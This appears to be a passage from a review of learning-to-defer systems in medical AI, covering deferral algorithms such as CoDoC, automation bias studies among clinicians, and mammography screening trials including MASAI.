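An added rule that uses only the classifier's score has a different weakness, because the person may judge one case better than another with the same score. Madras and colleagues tested this with data on criminal defendants and a simulated decision-maker. They reversed the decision-maker's answers 30% of the time for defendants younger than average. A jointly trained system learned to defer less often on young defendants, and the best such systems were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone. A threshold on the score could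 not have done this, because the score doesn't show the defendant's age.

Some systems that developers describe as learning to defer have no information about the person who receives the deferred cases. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a deferral network to sets of 50 diagnostic networks. When diagnosing fluid around the lung, their system deferred 36% of patients, while a version that did not use the networks' uncertainty had to defer 69% to reach the same score on the remaining patients. This is a large reduction, but the training loss gave deferral the same weight whether or not a doctor would have been right, which makes the method closer to abstention. The overall scores also count every deferred patient as correctly diagnosed by a doctor.

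Combining a fair person with a less fair model can produce a system that is less fair than either. Mozannar and Sontag measured this on Twitter posts, using a classifier for hate speech and offensive language. The classifier wrongly flagged posts in African-American English more often than other posts, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false-positive rates. The gap for a simulated person was 0.03. When a rule sent each post to whichever was more confident, the gap grew to 0.449. Joint training did not significantly reduce the gap. A developer therefore has to check the fairness of the combined decisions.

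### CoDoC

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic model for regulatory, engineering or intellectual property reasons. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) presents CoDoC, a deferral system designed for this situation. CoDoC does not use the images. To train it, a hospital needs the diagnostic model's score, the clinicians' decision, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or other follow-up for each past case.

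CoDoC uses these records to estimate how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for people with and without the disease. It smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't have too much influence. The developer chooses how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity, and CoDoC then finds the scores at which clinicians do better than the model. It typically accepts the model's answer at very low and very high scores and defers to clinicians in between.

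The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. CoDoC could pass cases to the usual British double reading. Dvijotham and colleagues report that it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading for everyone, while finding as many cancers. The specificities they list, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a reduction of about a fifth. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, so for roughly two thirds of the women the model alone would have decided whether to recall them.

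Another version deferred to one reader and used only 15% of that reader's time. At the setting that matches this workload, it caught 64.4% of the cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading, a difference of about 13 women, although the team describes it as more accurate than double reading. The statistical test allowed sensitivity to be up to five percentage points lower and still count as no worse, a margin that a screening programme may not accept.

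An American test of CoDoC used a different diagnostic model and deferred to a single radiologist. Specificity rose from 84.5% to 90.9% with about half the readings, while sensitivity stayed at 96.7%. But the test set had only about 30 women with cancer, too few to show that CoDoC misses no more cancers than radiologists do.

The team also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using data on 23,954 people in Dhaka. CoDoC improved three of the systems. For one, specificity rose from 62.7% to 67.7% at nearly the same sensitivity, and a radiologist had to read only about 26% of the X-rays. The other two systems were much better than the radiologists, and CoDoC did not improve them. To see whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate score ranges and trained it on the same cases used to test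 it. Even then, it gained almost nothing. A hospital can run this check before it pays for a deferral system.

All the evidence for CoDoC comes from old records. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the research "purely theoretical" and note that nobody ran CoDoC in a real clinic. The clinicians whose decisions trained CoDoC were not reading cases they knew a machine had picked out, and knowing that could change how they read them.

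Later work applies the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that draws on CoDoC to grade liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. Combining them cut the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74–92% on the test sets. In *ConfTriage* (2026), a language model estimates whether a lung nodule is cancerous and passes doubtful cases to a specialist image classifier. Deferring to another model may improve accuracy, but it doesn't add a human check.

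*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) proposes predicting when a radiologist will disagree with the AI. It used records from a chest X-ray aid already in clinical use, where radiologists disagreed with the AI in 6.5% of cases. The expected reduction in clinicians' work was 4.8%, far below the two thirds in CoDoC's English test, though the two workflows differ.

### Several experts

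When a system can defer to several doctors, the best rule is to find the doctor most likely to be right on the case and defer if the model is less likely to be right. Having several doctors also makes training harder. If a developer adds one deferral option per doctor to Mozannar and Sontag's loss, each training case gets a weight of one plus the number of doctors who were right. With five doctors, a case they all got right counts six times as much as one they all got wrong. Training therefore gives the least weight to cases that every doctor got wrong, where deferral doesn't help and a good model would be most valuable.

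*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem and an earlier remedy, which rewards only the highest-scoring doctor among those who were right. The remedy lowers the scores of the other doctors who were right. A specialist in a rare disease could start with a slightly lower score than a general radiologist and never catch up.

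Their alternative loss estimates the probability of each diagnosis and the reliability of each doctor separately. They proved that nearly minimizing this loss gives nearly optimal deferral decisions, and that the bound does not necessarily weaken as the number of doctors grows. The proof does not establish how much data a hospital needs to get near the minimum. In simulations the method kept using rare specialists, and on a set of clothing images it beat the loss with added deferral options in all 36 matched comparisons. The tests on real data used standard non-medical benchmarks.

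The system might also choose what information a doctor receives. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) studies a system that picks both an expert and a source of advice, such as a retrieved document, before seeing what the advice contains. The expert who performs best without advice may not be the best choice, because a source can correct one expert's mistakes and do little for another's. By the same reasoning, a hospital system could send a patient to a general doctor with an extra test instead of to a specialist without one.

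### Limited time

If doctors cannot take every case on which they would do better than the system, it should pass them the cases where they would improve accuracy most. Suppose a doctor has time for one of two scans. On the first, the model has a 0.60 chance of being right and the doctor 0.85. On the second, the model has a 0.50 chance and the doctor 0.60. The model is less sure about the second scan, but giving the doctor the first prevents more errors on average (0.25 compared with 0.10). Setting the charge $c$ to 0.15 makes the system defer only the first scan.

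A developer can raise $c$ until the average number of deferrals matches the doctors' capacity, but the daily number will vary. If scans arrive independently and the doctors can read 40 a day, a value of $c$ that produces 40 deferrals a day on average will produce more than 40 on nearly half of all days. The hospital must decide in advance whether the extra patients wait for a doctor or get the model's answer even though the system estimates that a doctor would judge their scans better.

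Passing more cases to doctors can also tire them and make them less accurate. A rule that assumes fixed accuracy would keep sending cases to a doctor who is no longer better than the model. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that treats a person's accuracy as a function of the work they have already done and limits how many cases the system may pass on.

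### Missing records of human judgement

Training a system to defer requires cases for which the developer knows both the person's answer and the correct one. Hospitals may have few of these, and none for a doctor who has just started. To work around this shortage, Mozannar and Sontag used people's labels for 5,000 photographs to estimate human errors on another 50,000. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for a method that trained the classifier and the model of the person separately. People alone scored 95.2%, about one point lower than the combined system, which still passed nearly half of the photographs to a person.

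A deferral rule trained on some doctors' records may work well enough for others. On the English mammograms, CoDoC improved on the sensitivity or specificity of every individual reader, including those whose decisions weren't used to train it. But its rule reflects readers' average performance, so it may defer too often to an unusually weak reader.

Records of extra information are often incomplete as well. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues address this by using one expert without advice as a reference. Suppose the reference is wrong 20% of the time, and a second expert who has the result of a certain test is wrong in 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The second expert's overall error rate is then $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$. Every record helps estimate how often the reference is wrong, even if nobody ordered the test.

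This method assumes that the developer knows, for every record, each expert's answer without advice and the probability that the record includes the extra information. It also assumes that, given the recorded inputs, this probability doesn't depend on the outcome. Hospital data could easily violate this second assumption, because a doctor may order a test after noticing something worrying that never enters the record. In experiments on fact-checking and on buying extra data about people, the researchers controlled which information was missing. For the same budget, buying some sources for more records usually worked better than buying every source for fewer records.

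### Experts who change

A person's accuracy can change within a day, so the best rule for passing cases to them depends on the time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If a model has a 0.80 chance of being right on a scan, the system should defer to a doctor whose chance is 0.85 in the morning but keep the scan if the doctor's chance drops to 0.75 by evening.

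Mou and colleagues trained a system to track such changes from the order of cases and the person's recent results. On photographs, with simulated people whose accuracy was based on that of real annotators, it raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points compared with a rule that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, but there were only 200 answers per annotator, so the smallest gain could have been chance. On chest X-rays, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The radiologist in that test was simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the daily decline to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a real department would probably be smaller.

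Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points on the photographs. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern, but the system gets it only for the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it may not detect that the doctor has recovered. It also takes over more decisions as the doctor tires, so human oversight is weakest when the doctor is least able to catch the model's mistakes.

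*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns case by case while the available experts and their reliability change. The paper proves that the method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule of a certain simple kind. After $T$ cases, the bound on the remaining gap is proportional to $T^{-1/3}$, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many cases. The proof requires technical conditions on the loss and assumes that the system learns after each case whether the chosen answer was right, which can take years in cancer screening.

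The method also chooses at random in a small share of cases so that it keeps learning about every option. The options include the possible diagnoses as well as the experts, so some patients would get a random diagnosis. A hospital could avoid this by using random choice only to send extra cases to doctors. That would also help it notice when a tired doctor has recovered, but the published guarantee does not cover this version.

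## Do people judge the cases passed to them as well as the design assumes?

People often judge the cases a system passes to them differently from the way they would judge the same cases in ordinary work. Most deferral systems assume otherwise. CoDoC, for example, estimates clinicians' accuracy from decisions they made without it. The rule that passes a case to whoever is more likely to be right then treats this estimate as fixed. As before, $y$ is the correct answer on case $x$ and $m$ is the clinician's. Let $D$ be the other cases that the system passes on, and $s$ the message that accompanies this one. The assumption is that

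$$P(m=y \mid x, D, s) = P(m=y \mid x)$$

It fails if either the mix of deferred cases or the message changes how often the clinician is right.

### The mix of deferred cases

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on the task of detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung, probably because a model trained on few examples of a condition is less sure about it. If collapsed lungs were as common in the test images as in training, images showing one would make up 12% to 16% of those deferred, four or five times their share of all images.

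The imbalance can be much greater. The team also trained models to sort photographs of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, and made one class rare in the training data. With two of the methods, that class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90%. With the third, which compares the model's confidence with an estimate of a person's, it rose from 46% to 67%.

Pesenti and colleagues tested how such a mix affects people by analysing the answers of 226 of the participants they recruited online, who each classified 150 galaxies. Smooth galaxies, one of the two classes, made up half the images for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third. All the groups' images came from the same pool, and nobody learned whether an answer was right. People did worse on whichever class was common. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, 62%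 when 90% were, and 79% when 10% were, though the difference between 72% and 79% could be chance.

Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the other two. The study's statistical test found no overall difference between the groups, probably because it weighted the two classes equally, so gains on the rare class offset losses on the common one. But when a system defers mostly one class, people lose accuracy on most of the cases. If a system could get 70% of these images right, and deferred them on the assumption that people would get 75% right, it would have done better to classify them itself.

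The team suggests that people expect a mix of answers and start to doubt themselves after giving the same one many times. Psychologists call this the test-taker's effect, after students who change correct answers in a multiple-choice exam because "B" has come up too often. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. When 90% of the images were smooth, participants called only about 57% of them smooth. If they had judged each image the way the balanced group did, they would have called about 67% smooth.

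In an exploratory analysis, the team also found that when people in the unbalanced groups switched answers, the new answer was wrong more often after a longer run of identical answers. This is weaker evidence, because the pattern would appear even if people judged every image independently. When most galaxies are smooth, a long run is more likely to be a run of "smooth" answers, and a switch away from it is usually wrong.

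The effect could be very different in a hospital. The participants were lay people who had just learned the task. The researchers also removed unclear images, but a hospital's system would mostly pass unclear cases to radiologists. Radiologists know that most screening exams are normal, so a long run of normal ones shouldn't surprise them.

Radiologists have a different problem with unbalanced cases. They miss rare ones, which is called the *prevalence effect*. In an artificial baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, the usual explanation is that people give up sooner when targets are rare and inspect less of the image. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find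 It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested for the effect in a clinic. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The percentage of cancers missed was much higher in ordinary work than when six radiologists later read the same 100 exams in one session.

The galaxy participants made the opposite error, assigning too many images to the rare class. The results may differ because a galaxy is easy to find in the photograph, whereas a tumour may be a small spot that a reader who stops searching early never looks at.

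Rule-out also makes disease more common among the cases people read, raising the share of sick people from 1% to 8% in the earlier worked example. The prevalence effect suggests that readers would then miss fewer of them but raise more false alarms. Among the cleared cases, only about one person in 900 is sick. The same effect suggests that auditors who re-read a random sample of these cases would be more likely to miss any sick people in it, so an audit that finds none is less reassuring than it seems.

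This effect is hard to remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce it. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, which was to give them bursts of cases in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer. It also increased false alarms.

### Telling people that the system deferred

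A message about the deferral can make people's judgments more or less accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI had deferred all 80 photographs that each person judged, but the messages beside them varied. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they read only that the AI had deferred. The researchers think people took this message as a sign that the photograph was hard and concentrated more.

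Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. Without any mention of deferral, a correct prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. In general, if a correct prediction raises accuracy by $G$ and a wrong one lowers it by $L$, showing predictions helps only if the AI is right on a share $a$ of the cases such that

$$aG > (1-a)L, \quad \text{that is, } a > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

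Here the AI would have to be right on 63% of the photographs, but the researchers had picked photographs so that it was right on half. Across all the photographs it deferred, it was right on 58%, which is still too few. A system defers the cases it is likely to get wrong, so its predictions are least useful on those cases. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other tasks or for experts.

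In another experiment, knowing about the deferral made little difference to accuracy. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 196 people identify objects in distorted photographs. People who knew that an AI had passed them the photographs got 84.5% right, and people who were given photographs from the same pool without being told got 83.7% right. A control group, whose photographs came from the whole test set, got 67.1% right. Most of the gain over the control group probably came from the choice of photographs, since the AI passed people the ones it predicted they would identify better than it could. The researchers attribute the gain to people's greater confidence in their own ability, but easier photographs would raise both confidence and accuracy.

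*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test for hospitals. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases based on real ones. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD (a chronic lung disease), or any combination of these. An AI gave a score for each condition. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong scores, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table shows treatment decisions for the conditions whose scores they replaced.

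| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Treated without the condition | Untreated with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Mostly wrong scores | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Deferral message | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong scores eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. From records of unaided decisions, a designer would expect 31 of 100 patients with a condition to go untreated, but the actual number was 42. The clinicians had confirmed in advance that they understood a deferral gave no information about whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken it to mean that the patient didn't, or focused on the conditions with visible scores.

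Most of the increase in missed treatment came from clinicians who had never used such tools. Training might therefore help, although the experienced users also differed from them in age and profession. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase. But the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, and a real system would hide incorrect scores less reliably.

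### Following wrong advice and missing what the system did not flag

Many systems give advice on every case instead of deferring. Automation bias can then cause two kinds of error, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, call commission and omission. A doctor makes a commission error by adopting a wrong suggestion, and an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Experiments mostly count commission errors, which are easier to provoke. The failures to treat patients in Jabbour and colleagues' study resemble omission errors, since clinicians overlooked conditions for which the AI gave no score.

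Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The drops would probably be smaller in practice, because the experiment's first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

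Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six written cases. Doctors offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those offered error-free ones. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

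Citing sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, saw an answer with cited sources from an AI called CORA, and then decided whether to change their own. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the cause could run the other way, since a doctor who finds an answer convincing may also read its sources more generously.

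Doctors can also trust a system too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's advice. Dermatologists who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time, while those who were right kept their answer despite incorrect advice 86% of the time. With the advice, the dermatologists' accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

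People can show automation bias even when an aid helps them overall. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. By the formula above, this aid would help as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time. Accurate systems also give people few wrong suggestions to follow. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 2.3% of 5,264 assisted readings, while 9.1% of the readings went from a wrong diagnosis without the AI to a right one with it.

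How well people judge cases also depends on when they see the advice. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared showing an aid's marks on a mammogram from the start with showing them only after participants had searched the image. When participants searched first, they missed fewer cancers without raising more false alarms. Searching first takes longer, which is a drawback if a hospital bought the system to save time.

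### Time pressure, workload and loss of skill

Time pressure can make wrong advice more harmful. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one after seeing the AI's. A time limit made these errors larger, because experts moved further towards the AI's number, but it did not make them more common. Earlier studies of time pressure had mixed results, and some found that people relied on automation less when hurried.

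Deferral can also leave people with more work than the number of cases suggests. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 easy exams at one minute each and 20 hard ones at four minutes each. If the system takes all the easy exams, it removes 80% of the cases but only half of the 160 minutes of work. A hospital that cut radiologists' hours by 80% would leave them 32 minutes to do the remaining 80 minutes of work.

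Over time, doctors may lose skills they seldom use. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that researchers have already documented this among endoscopists who used AI in colonoscopies. The loss matters most when the system fails and every case goes to a person by default. Doctors who have read only deferred exams for several years may then have to read the whole list, and the safety case may still use their accuracy from before the hospital introduced the system.

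### When review makes a better system worse

When an AI is more accurate than doctors, having them review its output can lower its accuracy. Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that this is likely to happen in parts of medicine. Medical Economics reports that they cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI improved results when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in medical AI companies.

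Chanda and colleagues' results show how this can happen. Their counts imply the following breakdown of the doctors' 736 decisions.

| Before the doctor saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the doctor right | 48 | 31 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The doctors were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with CORA. But CORA itself was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the doctors would have done better by accepting its answer every time. They corrected 31 of CORA's errors but got 67 decisions wrong that CORA had got right. Their review was therefore worthwhile only if the errors it prevented were, on average, more than about twice as harmful as those it added. The doctors could have improved on CORA's accuracy, since always choosing correctly between their own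 answer and CORA's would have made them right 94% of the time.

The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study lost even more by distrusting the AI. Accepting all its advice would have corrected 1,384 wrong decisions and made 569 right ones wrong, a net gain of 815 correct decisions, but their actual net gain was 57. However, the researchers controlled when the advice was wrong, so these figures don't show how a real product would perform.

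Trials with general-purpose language models have had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 improves doctors' diagnoses. Doctors with GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on treatment decisions, GPT-4 improved doctors' scores but made them slower, and doctors using it did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises all three trials.

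These results are a strong argument against assuming that human review always makes a system safer. They give less support for removing doctors, because most of the evidence comes from written or simulated cases in which someone has already gathered the relevant facts. Catching a rare but disastrous error also counts no more than catching a minor one when accuracy is averaged.

The results also concern people who review an AI's answers, and people may add more when the AI passes them selected cases. In experiments that Gupta (2019) describes, people and an AI together beat the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to hand over. When people chose, the combination did not beat the AI alone, because people were poor at judging which cases they would get right. Hemmer and colleagues found a similar benefit in classifying photographs, where the AI alone was right on 75.8%, people alone on 67.1%,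 and the two together on 80.0%. People improved the result despite being less accurate overall, because they decided only the cases where they were likely to be more accurate than the AI.

### Testing people and the system together

A developer cannot predict how accurate users will be with the system by testing each separately. A test of the two together needs the intended users, the mix of cases they will receive and the messages they will see. It should compare their joint accuracy with that of people alone and the system alone on similar cases. If Chanda and colleagues' study had reported only the comparison with people alone, CORA would have looked like a simple success.

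Besides overall accuracy, the test should count missed disease and false alarms separately, and report results separately for cases where the system gives a right answer, a wrong answer or none. It should also measure how often people adopt correct advice when they are wrong, how often they reject wrong advice when they are right, reading time, and queue length. After launch, regular sessions without the system would show whether users are losing skill.

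Measuring how people respond to wrong advice takes many cases, because a good system rarely gives any. Only 48 of the 736 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study tested whether a doctor would keep a right answer after getting wrong advice. Researchers can add deliberate errors, but if they add too many, users may learn to distrust the system and the test will no longer resemble normal use. A hospital could instead use the method that Evans and colleagues used for rare cancers, adding a few old exams that the AI is known to misjudge to the normal queue each week. The hospital already knows those patients' diagnoses, so a wrong answer in the test would not affect their care.

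## What have trials found when AI sorts or clears medical images?

The best evidence on AI that sorts or clears medical images comes from breast screening. In three large studies of real screening programmes, AI-supported reading found more cancers than ordinary double reading. But nearly every mammogram in all three studies was read by at least one radiologist, so none directly tested what happens to women whose mammograms no radiologist reads.

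### Sorting mammograms between one and two readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place at four sites in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each exam's risk from 1 to 10. Exams that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. This went further than triage, because most exams lost one of their two usual readings. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to view only after reading the images themselves.

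*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

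| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The interval cancer rate matters more for safety, because screening can find more cancers without making anyone safer. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding more of them only leads to needless treatment. The number found at screening also leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. If such a cancer grows quickly enough to cause symptoms, it is included in the interval cancer rate, whatever score the software gave. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at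 screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*.

Sensitivity has the same weakness as the detection count. Gommers and colleagues report that it rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but the extra cancers found at screening would have raised it to about 78% even if the interval cancer rate had stayed the same. Some of those 76 extra cancers may have been harmless. Although 53 were invasive, the number of invasive cancers of the lowest grade rose by 33. There was no increase, however, in lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are a particular worry for overtreatment.

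The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading could raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly ruled out an increase above that limit. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. The upper end would mean 280 more per million women screened.

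MASAI therefore supports the claim that Swedish screening can replace most second readings with this software without a large increase in missed cancers. This claim applies to the software and the trial's 16 radiologists working together. Under the protocol, radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of the women the software placed in this group. If they had recalled all of them, false alarms would have been much more common. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the AI group's detection rate was about 20% higher than the control group's among the first 80,033 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software, although the change could also be chance.

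Other hospitals may get different results. MASAI used one make of X-ray machine and one version of Transpara, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. An upgrade would change which women get a second reader, probably for the better, but MASAI did not test this. The time between screenings matters too. Most women in the trial were due back within two years, whereas in Britain a cancer that a single reader misses would normally have three years to grow before the woman's next screening.

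The Capital Region of Denmark has routinely used AI since November 2021 to sort mammograms by whether they need one reader or two, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. De Vries and colleagues report that reading workload there fell by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, while screening found one more cancer per 1,000 women. The analysis was retrospective, so other changes in the programme could explain some of the improvement.

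### Passing uncertain mammograms to a radiologist

In 2022, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a system that decided the cases it was confident about and deferred the rest to radiologists. One test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
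|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI when confident, radiologist otherwise | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was less accurate than the average radiologist overall but more accurate on the exams it did not defer. Having the AI judge those exams and radiologists judge the rest was therefore more accurate than either alone. The AI correctly cleared 63% of exams. These results supported testing deferral in a clinic, but they could not show that it was safe. The study included only cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so it did not test how the AI would handle the ones they missed. It also assumed that radiologists would judge deferred exams as they had in ordinary work.

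*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is a prospective study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites where radiologists could use software based on this approach. The software, from Vara, tagged exams as "normal" when it classified them as cancer-free with high confidence. It showed a warning if a radiologist judged an exam normal that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists still read every exam, so the study tested the software only as an adviser.

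The study estimated that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, with slightly fewer recalls. However, the study did not assign exams to the two groups at random. Some radiologists read the exams tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, which left fewer cancers to find in the AI group. Before correction for this habit, the rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it. The correction was reasonable, but it accounts for more than half of the estimated benefit.

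The warnings provide more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists rejected the other warnings, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer, because the study has not reported interval cancers.

Deferral may also divide radiologists' attention unevenly among patients. In a Dutch study that RSNA describes, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score. A system that deferred uncertain cases would send radiologists a larger share of these women's exams than of other women's.

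### Clearing mammograms without a reader

Three studies provide data for estimating how many additional cancers screening would miss if AI cleared low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The table therefore counts only cancers that radiologists had found.

| Study | Exams the AI would clear | Cancers among them that radiologists found | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, past exams | About 712,000 (70%) | 107 | 1 in 6,700 |
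| Germany, Eisemann and colleagues | 262,055 (57%) | 45 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Córdoba, Spain | 19,917 (64%) | 11 | 1 in 1,800 |

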